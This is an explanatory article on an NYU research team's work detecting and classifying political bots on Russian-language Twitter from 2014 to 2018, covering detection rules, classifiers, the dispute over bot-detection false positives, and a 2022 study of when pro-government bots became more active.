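# Joshua Tucker's research on political bots in Russian Twitter

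## Why the team began counting Russian bots, and its first attempt (to 2016)

Political bots are social media accounts that use software to post about politics automatically. Between about 2015 and 2022, a group at New York University (NYU) studied them on Russian-language Twitter, where Vladimir Putin's supporters and critics still argued openly after the state had taken over national television. The group built tools to find bots and sort them by political side. In *Why Botter*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022) later tested when pro-government bots became more active.

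The political scientist Joshua A. Tucker led the group. According to his curriculum vitae, he came to NYU in 2006, after a first book on how regional economies affected voting in Russia and four other post-communist countries. In 2012 he shared a grant of almost $1 million from the US National Science Foundation for research on social media and political participation. The grant helped pay for the laboratory that collected the tweets, which Tucker directed with Richard Bonneau, a professor of biology and computer science, and others. Sergey Sanovich and Denis Stukal joined the work as doctoral students, and Tucker chaired Sanovich's dissertation committee (Sanovich 2023).

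In a 2019 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, the four described how they divided the work. Stukal analysed the data, Sanovich supervised the people who labelled accounts by hand, Tucker and Bonneau oversaw data collection, and all four worked on the research design and the detection methods. Tucker mostly directed the research and helped design it. Stukal wrote the code for the first study.

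### Bots, trolls and cyborgs

The team used "bot" only for an account that a program controls. People set up these accounts, usually in bulk, and the program then posts material from news feeds, other accounts or search results. The team counted trolls as humans because a troll is a person, often paid, who posts under a false identity to influence or disrupt discussion.

Cyborgs are accounts that a program runs part of the time and a person runs the rest. The team's labelling instructions describe a typical cyborg, which posts a long run of retweets (other people's posts, passed on) showing alleged atrocities by Ukrainian soldiers, then suddenly replies to another user to wish them a nice morning. In *NYU Researchers Make Breakthrough in Russian Bot Detection* (2018), an article in NYU's student newspaper, WSN, Sanovich explained that occasional human activity helps an account get past Twitter's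 bot filters.

Two numbers describe how well a method finds bots. Precision is the share of accounts flagged as bots that really are bots, and recall is the share of all bots that the method flags. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a method flags 50 accounts, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but its recall is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. A more cautious method might flag ten accounts and get every one right, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

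### How a government can answer its critics online

Tucker told WSN that the team initially wanted to know how authoritarian regimes respond to online opposition, a broader question than bots. Stukal recalled in the same article that in 2014 people mainly thought of social media as a "liberation technology" that would help citizens organize and societies become more democratic.

In the working paper *Turning the Virtual Tables*, Sanovich, Stukal and Tucker (2016) sorted a government's possible responses by what an internet user experiences. A government can act offline by passing laws, prosecuting or threatening bloggers, or pushing a website's owner to sell. It can restrict access by technical means, such as blocking pages or flooding a site with requests until it goes down. Or it can join the conversation itself, through officials who blog, paid commenters or bots. Earlier scholars had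 mostly grouped these tools by their technology or their effects. The NYU team wanted to separate joining in from blocking because a user who meets a blocked page sees only a result, while a user who gets a reply from a paid troll is dealing with the state, usually without knowing it. The reply also leaves a public record that researchers can collect.

Russia had tried all three options, and the authors' history of the period from 2000 tries to explain the order. In his first two terms, Putin brought national television under control but left the internet almost alone, apart from surveillance. Only about 2% of Russian adults went online daily in 2002, so there was little to gain from censorship. The authors also trace this approach to the Soviet state, which monopolized mass media but let people use telephones and typewriters while monitoring their use. Online news sites and blogs flourished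 as a result of Putin's approach.

By 2008 daily internet use had reached 16%, and Dmitry Medvedev had become president. National television stayed loyal to Putin, now prime minister, so Medvedev looked for supporters on the internet. He opened a blog and a Twitter account, and his aides argued with critics in public. Pro-government youth movements did the same less skillfully, and bots came with them. The bots first flooded opposition blogs and later pushed pro-government posts up the rankings. The search company Yandex closed its list of top blog posts in 2009, after bots had swamped it.

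Mass protests followed in 2011 and 2012, which demonstrators organized partly through social media, and Putin returned to the presidency. The protesters were largely the people Medvedev had courted online. In the authors' reading, Putin gave up on winning them over and turned to force. A law of July 2012 created a national blacklist of websites, and from December 2013 prosecutors could have a site blocked without a court order. In March 2014, during the conflict with Ukraine, the authorities blocked three opposition news sites and the blog of opposition leader Alexey Navalny.

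Blocking had limits, though, and in December 2014 the government used all three options within a few weeks. Navalny's supporters had announced a rally for the day of a court verdict against him. The authorities asked two social networks to block the event's page, and the Russian network VKontakte complied. Facebook blocked one page inside Russia but, after an outcry abroad, refused to block any more, and over 33,000 people signed up on a second page. The authorities then moved the court date forward by two weeks, with less than a day's notice. Meanwhile, pranksters had tricked well-known Navalny supporters into reading out on video the address of a supposed rally website that led to anti-Navalny clips.

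The government kept joining the conversation after 2012. The authors argue that officials now wanted to repeat the official message, inflate its apparent popularity and clutter the channels that the opposition used, and had stopped trying to persuade anyone. Bots suit that work because it depends more on volume than on quality.

This account is plausible, but it covers only one country and relies on press reports and earlier scholarship. In an earlier draft, *Turning the Virtual Tables*, Sanovich, Stukal and colleagues (2015) conceded that any single case highlights some causes at the expense of others. Their list of causes ranged from the share of people online to rivalry inside the ruling group, and they did not try to rank them. The theory also concerns what governments do, whereas the data that followed came from tweets, which seldom show who paid for them. In this research, a "pro-government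 bot" is a bot whose posts support the Russian government, whoever runs it.

### Five rules for spotting a bot

The team began with bots for practical reasons. Bots produced by far the most material, and researchers had to remove it before they could study the human part of the conversation. An algorithm could also find bots in a way other researchers could repeat. The team may have had a personal reason too, since a footnote in the 2015 draft mentions that primitive bots had attacked one team member after tweets about Russian politics.

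In that draft, its first attempt, the team picked out 818 suspicious accounts from 2014, checked them by eye and judged 570 to be certainly bots. For the 2016 paper, the team enlarged the data and made the check much stricter. They gathered tweets containing words from a list that covered the whole political spectrum, including politicians' names, slogans and events like the Sochi Olympics. The collection ran from November 2013 to July 2015, with two interruptions, and held over 14 million tweets from about 1.3 million accounts whose account language was Russian.

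Next they applied five rules of thumb, each with a deliberately extreme cut-off.

Regular timing was the first sign. A simple bot may post on a schedule, while people post in fits and starts. Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on the difference. For the gaps between an account's tweets, the standard formula is

H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of gaps that have a given length and the sum runs over all the lengths that occur. Take an account that posts exactly every ten minutes. It has only one gap length, so p is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. Now take an account whose gaps last 5, 10, 20 or 60 minutes, each equally often. Every p is ¼, every length adds ¼ × 2 = ½ bit, and the total is 2 bits. The higher the number, the harder it is to guess when the next tweet will come.

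Sanovich and colleagues used an averaged version of the formula and printed it without the usual minus sign, which would make every score zero or negative. This looks like an error in the text, not the calculation, because their chart of the scores runs upward from zero. The averaging is a bigger problem because it can make heavy posting look like regular posting. They divided the sum by the number of gaps, so an account with four gaps, all different, scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, while an account with 256 gaps, all different, scores 8 ÷ 256, or about 0.03. The second account gets the lower score even though it is less predictable. In the 2015 draft, which used the same average, the rule based on this score was the least reliable, and most of its false alarms were news organizations that tweeted all day.

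Two more rules were based on an account's connections. People seldom follow dull automated accounts, but these accounts may follow thousands of people to get a few to follow back. The team therefore looked for accounts with fewer than one follower for every hundred accounts they followed. It treated accounts that followed nobody as a separate group, because calculating their ratio would mean dividing by zero. The last two rules covered accounts that repeated their own tweets and accounts that posted the same text as others. One text appeared 24,558 times in the collection.

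| Rule | Cut-off | Accounts selected | Judged bots | Judged human | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular timing | 100 lowest entropy scores among accounts with 300+ tweets | 100 | 83 | 2 | 11 |
| Follows nobody | 300+ tweets | 99 | 82 | 1 | 13 |
| Few followers per account followed | Ratio below 0.01 and 50+ tweets | 135 | 77 | 0 | 51 |
| Repeats itself | 50+ repetitions | 90 | 72 | 4 | 12 |
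| Repeats others | 1,000+ repetitions | 102 | 93 | 1 | 8 |
| All rules, without duplicates | | 512 | 394 | 7 | 95 |

The remaining 16 accounts were cyborgs, spam or the official accounts of organizations.

### What the coders found

The verdicts in the table came from 20 Russian political science students who knew Twitter well. Each practised on 20 other accounts and had a 90-minute training call with one of the authors. The team then split them at random into four groups of five. The members of each group judged the same accounts independently, and a verdict counted only if at least four agreed.

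The five coders agreed on 417 of the 512 accounts and judged 394 of these to be bots. The working paper gives the share of bots as 77% "of the accounts classified reliably", but 77% is the share of all 512 accounts; among the 417 reliably coded ones it is about 94%. The team's own summary of the published version, *Turning the Virtual Tables* (Sanovich, Stukal and Tucker 2018, in *Comparative Politics*), correctly uses all 512 as the base and calls the 77% "very conservative". That seems fair, because none of the five coders chose "human" for 70 of the 95 unclear accounts. They mostly disagreed about whether these accounts were bots, cyborgs or spam.

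This result is a little less impressive for two reasons. First, the coders saw reconstructions of accounts, with the profile and up to 100 tweets, rather than the live accounts. Since the collection held only tweets with political keywords, a person who chatted about football and also shared political headlines would have appeared to post only headlines. Second, bots were very common to begin with, so it is less impressive that the rule found mostly bots. When the team later drew accounts at random to train a first automatic classifier, it found an "overwhelming" presence of bots there too, although only one member did the labelling.

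This design could not measure recall, because the team examined only 512 extreme cases out of some 1.3 million accounts and never learned how many bots were among the rest. The rules found 39% of the bots if the whole collection contained 1,000, but less than 0.1% if it contained 500,000, with the same precision in either case. The five sets also barely overlapped, with only 14 duplicates among 526 selections, so each rule was catching a different sort of bot, and a sixth rule might well have caught more. The team acknowledged that it could not estimate recall, and this was one reason it moved on to trained classifiers.

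About four in ten of the confirmed bots posted news headlines with links, and another four in ten posted headlines without links, probably to lift stories in search rankings. The students assigned an account to a political side only if its bias was obvious to a casual reader, and most were classed as neutral. Of the 75 bots with a clear side, 42 (56%) supported the Russian government and 33 supported the Russian opposition or Ukraine, although the press at the time wrote about political bots in Russia almost entirely as the Kremlin's.

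The 2015 draft had produced an even odder result, with 36 pro-government bots against 85 on the other sides. Neither ratio is strong evidence about Twitter as a whole, since the samples are small and depend on which rules picked the accounts. The team suggested that the government might prefer paid trolls, which its opponents could less easily afford, and could not rule out that some of the nastier "pro-Ukrainian" bots were fakes meant to discredit Ukraine. But the finding was enough to show that nobody could count the bots in Russian political Twitter and treat the total as a measure of what the government was doing.

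## Finding the bots and sorting them by political side (2017 to 2019)

The five rules of thumb picked out only extreme cases. To judge every account in its collection, the team needed a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into categories. In *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter* (2017), Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues built one and applied it to tweets from 2014 and 2015.

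Many researchers already used Botometer, a program from Indiana University that scores Twitter accounts for how much they resemble bots. In *Why Botter*, Stukal and colleagues give two reasons it did not suit their research. Botometer is a general tool, but bots differ a great deal between countries and periods. It also looks up an account on Twitter at the moment of the query, so a query in the summer of 2020 shows the account as it was then. By that time, Twitter might have banned the account or its owner might have started using it for something else. To learn which accounts had been bots during the annexation of Crimea, the team needed a tool that worked on stored tweets.

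### How the detector worked

Human coders labelled the examples. According to WSN, more than 50 Russian undergraduates spent 15 weeks going through political posts from 2014 and 2015. *The Use of Twitter Bots in Russian Political Communication*, the PONARS Eurasia memo by Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2019), reports that the labelled set contained over 1,000 accounts. As before, several coders judged each account, and a label counted only if they closely agreed.

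The team then measured more than four dozen features of each account. Some came from its tweets, such as the device it posted from, how regular the gaps between tweets were, and the share of hashtags. Others came from its profile, such as the ratio of followers to accounts followed, or whether it still had Twitter's default picture.

Next, the team drew ten random samples from the labelled accounts and trained four classifiers on each sample, 40 in all:

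- Ridge logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the account is a bot. The "ridge" part keeps the weights small, so that a quirk of the sample does not count for too much.
- A support vector machine treats accounts as points in space and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between bots and humans.
- Gradient boosted trees are a series of short chains of yes-or-no questions, each built to reduce the errors that the earlier ones left.
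- Adaptive boosting also builds up a series of simple rules, but after each rule it gives more weight to the accounts that the rule got wrong.

The team used 40 classifiers, four for each of ten samples. It called an account a bot if all four classifiers flagged it in at least six of the samples.

Under this rule, an account can get more votes than another and still not count as a bot when the other does. If three of the four classifiers flag an account in all ten samples, it gets 30 of 40 possible votes but does not count as a bot, because no sample is unanimous. An account that gets all four votes in six samples and none in the other four does count as a bot, with only 24 votes.

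The team accepted this because it cared more about precision than recall. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of bots and mistakenly flags 10% of humans would flag 450 of 500 bots and 50 of 500 humans, so its precision and recall would both be 90%. If four such classifiers made their mistakes independently, the accounts flagged by all four would include about 66% of the bots (0.9⁴) but only one in 10,000 humans (0.1⁴). That leaves about 328 bots and almost certainly no humans, so precision rises to nearly 100% while recall drops to 66%.

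Real classifiers gain less than this because all four learn from the same labels. If the students mistook a certain kind of person for a bot, all four classifiers would tend to repeat the mistake, and requiring a unanimous vote would not correct it. The majority vote across ten training samples reduces a different source of error. With only about a thousand labelled accounts, an account's classification can depend on which of them were drawn for training, and using ten samples offsets some of that chance variation.

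### What it found in 2014 and 2015

NYU's press release, *How do you spot a Russian bot?* (2017), describes the data as about 15 million tweets from about 230,000 Russian accounts. The tweets date from February to October 2014 and from the end of January to December 2015, periods that included the annexation of Crimea, the fighting in eastern Ukraine and the murder of the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov. Bots produced more than half the tweets on most days, and their share rose sharply around the annexation. Stukal told WSN that their share reached 80% on some days.

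These percentages are easy to misquote because each is a share of a different total. The table adds two later figures, one from *Why Botter* covering 2014–2016 and one from the PONARS memo covering 2014–2018.

| Bot share | Share of what | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% on most days, up to 80% | Each day's tweets by accounts actively tweeting about Russian politics | 2014–2015 |
| 67% (nearly 63,000) | The 93,000 accounts active in both stretches of the data | 2014–2015 |
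| Around half | Accounts that regularly tweeted about Russian politics | 2014–2016 |
| About 24% (over 450,000) | All 1.88 million Russian-language accounts in the collection | 2014–2018 |

The share of accounts that are bots falls as the group gets wider. This is to be expected, because a person may tweet about politics once, during a crisis, and never again, while a bot keeps posting until somebody stops it. A rule that selects persistent accounts will therefore tend to select bots. None of the four figures measures the share of bots among all Russian Twitter users or how many bot tweets people read.

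MediaWell's research review *Algorithms, Automation, and Misinformation* (2020) contrasts the Russian bot share of "around half" with an estimate of 9–15% for English-language Twitter. It attributes the gap partly to Twitter's small Russian audience of about 9 million users. Some of the gap probably also arises because the Russian figure covers only accounts that discuss politics.

The software or device an account posted from was among the best predictors of whether it was a bot. People often tweeted from phones, while bots mostly used web-based platforms. People's tweets also included a location more often, and bots retweeted more. Otherwise the two kinds of account looked fairly similar, which Stukal took as a sign that the bots were relatively sophisticated.

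He also gave WSN's readers signs of a bot to look for, including a long string of digits in the name and very frequent tweeting. But according to the laboratory's summary of the 2017 paper, most bots did not tweet much more often than humans, at least about politics. An account that tweets all day may well be a bot, but someone who looks only for such accounts will miss most bots.

### Were the bots writing for search engines?

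The most common type of bot posted news headlines without a link to the story. Bonneau suggested in the press release that the purpose might be to promote particular stories and media outlets in search rankings. If a search engine treats Twitter mentions as a sign of public interest, thousands of copies of a headline could raise the story's ranking.

In its abstract, the team calls the evidence that bots spread news stories and promoted the media behind them "suggestive". The short description on the laboratory's website goes further and presents the manipulation of search rankings as a finding. The abstract's cautious wording fits the data better, because tweets can show what the bots posted but not whether any search ranking changed. In the 2019 memo, the team still listed whether the bots were aimed at people or at other algorithms as a question for future research.

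A 2019 study of Turkey makes the idea more believable. According to MediaWell, it found that attackers trying to manipulate Twitter's list of trending topics got their chosen keywords onto it in 90% of cases. But search engines work differently from Twitter's list. The headlines may also have been easy filler that kept accounts looking active until their owners had a use for them.

### Sorting the bots by side

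Once found, the bots still had to be sorted by political side, and a headline bot may not have one. In *For Whom the Bot Tolls*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2019) trained a second program to separate pro-government, anti-government and neutral bots. Coders labelled almost 2,000 bots for this purpose. The program used over 30,000 features of the bots' text: the most common words and word pairs, the hashtags, and the domains of linked websites.

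The program was a feed-forward neural network, in which numbers pass through several layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a transformed result. The final layer gives a probability for each political side. During training, the computer adjusts the weights to match the coders' labels as closely as possible. The layers help because they let the network use combinations of words, and single words can be poor clues. All sides tweeted about Crimea, for example, but the word together with a certain hashtag or news site may indicate the side.

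This method doesn't require a leaked list linking accounts to an organization or prior scores for politicians' positions. *Why Botter* reports that the network's precision for pro-government bots is 0.97, so about 97 of every 100 bots it labels pro-government are correctly labeled. This figure measures only the sorting, not the bot detection. If the detector had a precision of 90%, for example, and its errors were independent of the network's, about 87 of every 100 accounts in the final group would be both bots and pro-government (0.90 × 0.97).

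The PONARS memo gives the fullest results. The team collected over 36 million tweets from 2014 to 2018 that contained at least one of 86 political keywords. It counted an account as Russian if the account's language was set to Russian for at least 75% of its political tweets, a test that a user in Ukraine could easily meet. Many of the 450,000 accounts flagged as bots had tweeted too little to reveal a side, so the team kept only the roughly 120,000 that had over 10 tweets after 2015 or over 100 before 2016. It also split the anti-government group in two. Pro-Kyiv bots criticized only Russia's part in the conflict over Crimea and eastern Ukraine, while pro-opposition bots attacked the Kremlin on a wider range of subjects.

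| Side | Bots | Share of bots | Tweets | Retweets, as share of tweets | Average copies of a repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55,730 | 46% | 5.9 million | 7% | 6.7 |
| Pro-government | 32,479 | 27% | 4.4 million | 66% | 1.0 |
| Pro-opposition | 20,881 | 17% | 2.7 million | 73% | 0.3 |
| Pro-Kyiv | 10,993 | 9% | 1.9 million | 71% | 0.04 |

Together these bots made up about 6% of the accounts in the collection and posted about 41% of its tweets. Their share of tweets is partly a result of choosing the more active bots. Even so, they averaged only about 124 political tweets each in five years, or one every two weeks, so the volume came from the number of accounts.

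The two sides were almost equal in number, with 32,479 pro-government bots and 31,874 that supported the opposition or Kyiv. This agrees with the rough balance in the team's small 2016 sample. But among long-lived accounts, those with at least ten tweets in each year from 2015 to 2017, pro-government bots were the largest group. They also clearly posted the most during the most active phase of Russia's involvement in Ukraine in 2014. Neutral bots made up nearly half of all active bots until late 2017, when the shares of pro-government and pro-opposition bots both rose.

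About two thirds or more of the political bots' tweets were retweets. Pro-Kyiv bots mostly retweeted one Ukrainian news account, and pro-opposition bots retweeted Navalny or an account that posted jokes about Russian politics. Pro-government bots drew on a wider range of sources, including the newspaper Vzglyad. This suggests that the political bots amplified messages that people or media outlets had already written. Neutral bots hardly retweeted at all, but repeatedly posted the same texts and used more hashtags.

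The team labeled a bot "neutral" if it did not clearly belong in another group. A bot that posted only headlines from a state news agency could therefore count as neutral if its selection of stories did not look biased, even though it would still have spread the state's version of events.

The memo also reports that most of the bots dated from 2012 and 2013, and that the pro-government ones were slightly younger than the pro-opposition ones. The team saw this as support for its view that the Kremlin had been catching up with opponents who used social media first. The support is weak because the tweets begin in 2014, so any older pro-government bots that Twitter had already removed would be missing.

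*Why Botter* classifies 49% of the bots as neutral, 27% as pro-government and 24% as friendly to the government's opponents. The corresponding shares for the 120,000 bots in the memo are 46%, 27% and 27%, with pro-opposition and pro-Kyiv bots combined. The later paper's figures probably come from a subset, also reported in the memo, of almost 93,000 bots whose side the network had predicted with a probability above 0.9.

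Finding out who ran these bots might take intelligence or leaked data, as MediaWell points out.

### The dispute over bot detection

While the team was publishing these results, other researchers began to doubt the whole field. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. These were members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly declared bots, and labelled accounts from Botometer's developers. They recorded the scores of 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

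Botometer separated US politicians from bots well, but it separated German politicians from bots much less well. Its scores also changed during the three months. With a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 27% of the newly collected bots scored above the cut-off at some times and below it at others, so a researcher could get different bots on different days.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's most important point was that the tool's precision depends on how common bots are. Most Twitter accounts belong to people, so even a small error rate among them means that many people are counted as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data so that 15% of accounts were bots, an earlier estimate for Twitter. With the same cut-off, 59% of the accounts labeled as bots were bots (precision), and the tool found about 20% of all the bots (recall). When they used German members of parliament as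 the human accounts, precision fell to 24%, so about three in four accounts labeled as bots belonged to politicians.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots based on Botometer scores. They did not find a single social bot and concluded that such studies had investigated false positives.

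Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians with scores above the cut-off and found possible automation in one, who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter. Most of the others were inactive. The developers also released a new version, which combines classifiers that each specialize in one kind of bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that it performed better overall but thought their main criticisms still applied.

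Several of these criticisms do not affect the NYU detector much. It was trained on Russian accounts, so it was not classifying accounts in an unfamiliar language. It used stored tweets, so its results did not depend on the date of the query. Bots were also far more common in its data, which raises precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. For example, a detector that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans has a precision of about 74% if 15% of accounts are bots, and about 94% if half are.

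That advantage is smaller in the later work. The detector flagged only 24% of the 1.88 million accounts collected, and for many of those it had just a few tweets to analyze. The 450,000 flagged accounts may therefore include a larger proportion of people than the accounts flagged as bots in the 2017 study.

Gallwitz and Kreil also looked for a narrower category, the "social bot," which they defined as an automated account that a malicious actor runs to manipulate public opinion. A program that posts headlines is a bot under the NYU definition but not necessarily under theirs. Their result therefore does not contradict the NYU counts, but it is a good reason to ask for proof that flagged accounts are automated.

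The NYU team could not fully provide that proof, because its detector relied on students' judgements of how accounts looked, and nobody had a list from Twitter or the bots' owners to check those judgements against. A bot that fooled the students entered the training data as a human. Stukal and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may therefore have missed the most sophisticated bots. The team also dropped accounts on which the students disagreed, which made the labels cleaner but left the hardest cases out of any test on labelled accounts.

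This difficulty is common to the whole field. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) criticize how researchers gathered and labelled the accounts they use to test detectors. Bots from one network often share a quirk introduced by their maker. A classifier that learns this quirk can score almost perfectly on other accounts from that network but miss another network altogether.

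General bot-detection tools have since addressed one of the NYU team's original complaints. *BotArtist* (2023) presents a detector that needs only a few details from an account's profile, so it can classify old data without querying Twitter. The detector scored best on only three of nine test datasets, and its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 83 out of 100.

Neither Rauchfleisch and Kaiser nor Gallwitz and Kreil tested the NYU detector. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise anyone who builds a classifier to have people judge a sample of the accounts it has sorted, then measure how far the people and the classifier agree beyond chance. The NYU team reports no such check on the 450,000 accounts in its memo. Such a check would find people whom the detector had mistaken for bots, but it would not catch bots good enough to fool the human coders. If one political side ran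 more of those bots than the other, the near tie between pro-government bots and their opponents could be wrong in either direction.

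## When pro-government bots became more active (the 2022 study)

In *Why Botter*, Stukal and colleagues tried to infer the purpose of Russia's pro-government bots from when they posted. If the people behind the bots want to keep citizens away from street protests, the bots should post more around protests. If they want to stop the opposition from dominating online discussion, the bots should post more on days when the opposition posts more.

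### Why run bots at all?

Bots are cheaper than paid trolls because they don't need a salary. Once someone has written the program, a bot costs almost nothing and keeps running until its owner or the platform shuts it down. Bots are also hard to trace. Trolls usually work in one place, and their internet addresses can lead investigators there, whereas a bot can run on rented servers anywhere in the world. In *How Pro-Regime Bots are Used in Russia to Demobilize Opposition* (2022), a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Tucker also pointed to the scale at which bots can operate. One bot in the study, which used the old-fashioned name Yermolay, had posted over 12,000 tweets and had six followers.

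Some buyers of pro-government bots may be outside the Kremlin. Stukal and colleagues cite reports that Moscow's government used fake accounts to support a disputed housing programme before the city's 2018 mayoral election. They also cite a Russian study of regional governors' Instagram accounts, which found that bots made up between 13% and 63% of the followers. The Kremlin had told governors to pay more attention to social media, and staff who did not know how to attract real followers could use bots to raise the follower counts.

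Politicians and businesspeople may also use bots to show loyalty. A businessman who pays for pro-government bots can tell officials about it privately and hope for favours or easier access to public money. The public will probably never find out, so he risks little embarrassment.

Tucker and his co-authors assume only that whoever ran the bots wanted them to influence other users as much as possible, and they do not claim to know who those people were. This assumption fits the loyalty motive poorly, because a businessman who wants credit from an official needs bots that look busy, whether or not anyone reads them.

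### Two hypotheses and four behaviours

The theory starts with a citizen who is deciding whether to support the opposition and weighs the likely benefits against the costs. Bots could influence that choice by making opposition news harder to find, by making the government look popular, or by harassing activists so that joining them seems dangerous. The team turned these ideas into four behaviours it could count:

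- Bots post more tweets, which buries news about the opposition.
- Bots retweet a wider range of accounts, which distracts people with news of every kind.
- Bots mention Putin more often. The team called this "cheerleading", after earlier research on China, where paid commenters praised the government.
- Bots mention Navalny more often. The team called this "negative campaigning".

The offline demobilization hypothesis predicts all four behaviours around street protests, and the online agenda control hypothesis predicts the same four during spikes in online opposition activity. Both hypotheses can be true at once.

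### How the test worked

The team had about 32 million political tweets that some 1.4 million Russian-language accounts posted from 2015 to 2018. Its detection and sorting programs found tens of thousands of pro-government bots, but the study used only 1,516 that they identified with high confidence. These bots posted over a million of the tweets.

The researchers took their list of protests from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They checked the list against press coverage, added protests the database had missed, and kept only those with at least 1,000 participants. Because media in Russia may play down protests, they repeated the analysis with two other protest databases and got similar results.

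The team measured the opposition's online activity by counting the daily tweets of 15 accounts belonging to activists, independent journalists and sympathetic media. According to Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Detail Use of Bots to Quash Russian Opposition, Cheerlead for Putin*, the accounts included those of the blogger Rustem Adagamov, the exiled oligarch Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Boris Nemtsov and the independent broadcaster Dozhd. The team defined an opposition spike as a day when the 15 accounts together posted at least five times as many tweets as on a median day in the month before and after.

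Only two of the 24 spikes fell on protest days, so the team could separate the bots' response to spikes from their response to protests. Something other than a large protest that day caused the other 22 spikes.

For comparison, the team picked ten "placebo" days at random, none of them close to a protest. If the bots had seemed to respond just as strongly on those days, the results for protests and spikes would have meant little.

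The team then used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts such as 0, 1 or 2 tweets a day. Its formula was

expected tweets = exp(aᵢ + bᵢ × protest + cᵢ × spike + dᵢ × placebo + m).

Protest, spike and placebo each equal 1 on a day of that type and 0 on any other day. The small i stands for an individual bot, so each bot has its own usual level of activity (a) and its own responses (b, c and d). The term m adjusts for busy and quiet months. Separate responses matter because some bots may post no more than usual on a protest day while others post far more.

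Because of the exponential, each response multiplies a bot's usual output. For example, if a spike triples the output of two bots that usually post 0.5 and 0.1 tweets a day, they post an extra 1 and 0.2 tweets a day, an average increase of 0.6. The team calculated this average across all the bots and months 1,000 times, varying the responses slightly each time to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, and then averaged the results.

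The team ran 191 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten of them would produce false alarms even if no effects existed. The team therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.05 ÷ 191, or about 0.00026.

This correction does not account for the fact that all the bots share the same 24 spike days. If one extraordinary event made every bot post more, the model would count up to 1,516 separate reactions. The formula adjusts for each month but not for each day, so the study's margins of error are probably too narrow. The placebo days offer some protection, since they show how much the bots' activity changed on ten days chosen at random.

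### What the bots did

The table gives the average change for one bot on one day.

| Behaviour | Opposition spike | Protest of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | About 1 more | About ¼ more |
| Range of accounts retweeted | Wider | Wider, by about half as much |
| Tweets mentioning Putin | About ½ more | Fewer than usual |
| Tweets mentioning Navalny | Barely different from placebo days | Slightly more |

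Bots posted more on both kinds of day, but the article reports that the increase was 2.7 times as large during spikes. The figures of one tweet and a quarter of a tweet must be rounded, since they would give a ratio of four. Increases of 0.8 and 0.3 tweets, for example, would give a ratio of about 2.7.

This ratio compares single days, which makes the response to protests look weaker than it was. The team repeated the analysis including up to three days before each protest, and the effect per day stayed about the same, so the bots must have posted a little more on those earlier days too. Over four days, an extra quarter of a tweet a day adds up to about one extra tweet per bot, as much as on a spike day. The spike effect, by contrast, dropped significantly when the team included neighbouring days. Anyone trying to keep people at home would want the bots active before the protest, so the timing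 fits offline demobilization better than the ratio suggests.

Pro-government bots may have retweeted a wider range of accounts partly because they tweeted more. About two thirds of their tweets were retweets, so a bot that posts more will usually retweet more, and probably from more accounts. CSMaP puts the increase on spike days at about half a retweet per bot, roughly what one extra tweet would produce without any change of tactics.

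The drop in Putin mentions on protest days is harder to explain this way, because the bots were posting more overall. They seem to have switched to other topics. Their owners may not have wanted Putin's name next to news of a protest, or news about the protest may have displaced news about him.

The Navalny result was the weakest. Mentions of him rose more on protest days than on placebo days, but much less than the other three behaviours rose on spike days. The authors count both hypotheses as rejected on this point. They also assumed that every mention of Navalny was hostile, because the bots were among the most openly partisan in their data. That is reasonable for insults, but it also treats a bot's retweet of a newspaper report on Navalny's arrest as an attack. Navalny was known for drawing large crowds to protests, so news about a protest would often include his name, and the small rise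 on protest days may not reflect a campaign against him.

The Putin count has the same weakness, because any tweet about him counted as cheerleading. Tucker and his coauthors conclude that bots acting together can shift the "volume and sentiment" of political tweets, but these tests counted tweets and names and did not measure tone.

The researchers found evidence that bots served both purposes, with more evidence for online agenda control. They had already reported this in *Bots for Autocrats* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper. They describe bots as a "universal soldier" that people can use for many purposes. In Hendrix's article, Tucker said that China pioneered ways to restrict content, while Russia was more inventive in changing the conversation, and he put bots in the Russian category.

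### How large was the effect?

Tucker and his coauthors call the effect on each bot relatively small, at about one extra tweet on a spike day. Across 1,516 bots, that adds up to some 1,500 extra tweets. About 750 of the bots' tweets that day are additional mentions of Putin. The same calculation gives roughly 380 extra tweets on a protest day.

The increase looks larger when compared with the bots' usual output. The 1,516 bots posted a million tweets over four years, which is about 700 a day in total, or roughly half a tweet each. Another 1,500 would about triple the daily total. But 24 spikes with 1,500 extra tweets each add up to 36,000, less than 4% of what the bots posted in four years, so most of their activity had nothing to do with opposition spikes.

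The authors call their totals a lower estimate because the 1,516 bots were only a small part of the roughly 30,000 pro-government bots in the 2019 memo by Stukal and colleagues. Multiplying the result by 20, which gives 30,000 extra tweets per spike, would probably produce too high a figure because the selected bots were unusually active. They averaged at least 660 political tweets each in four years, while the larger group averaged about 135 in five.

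### Did the opposition's tweets cause the bots' response?

The results show that the bots posted more when the opposition did. Stukal and colleagues need two assumptions to conclude that the opposition caused the increase.

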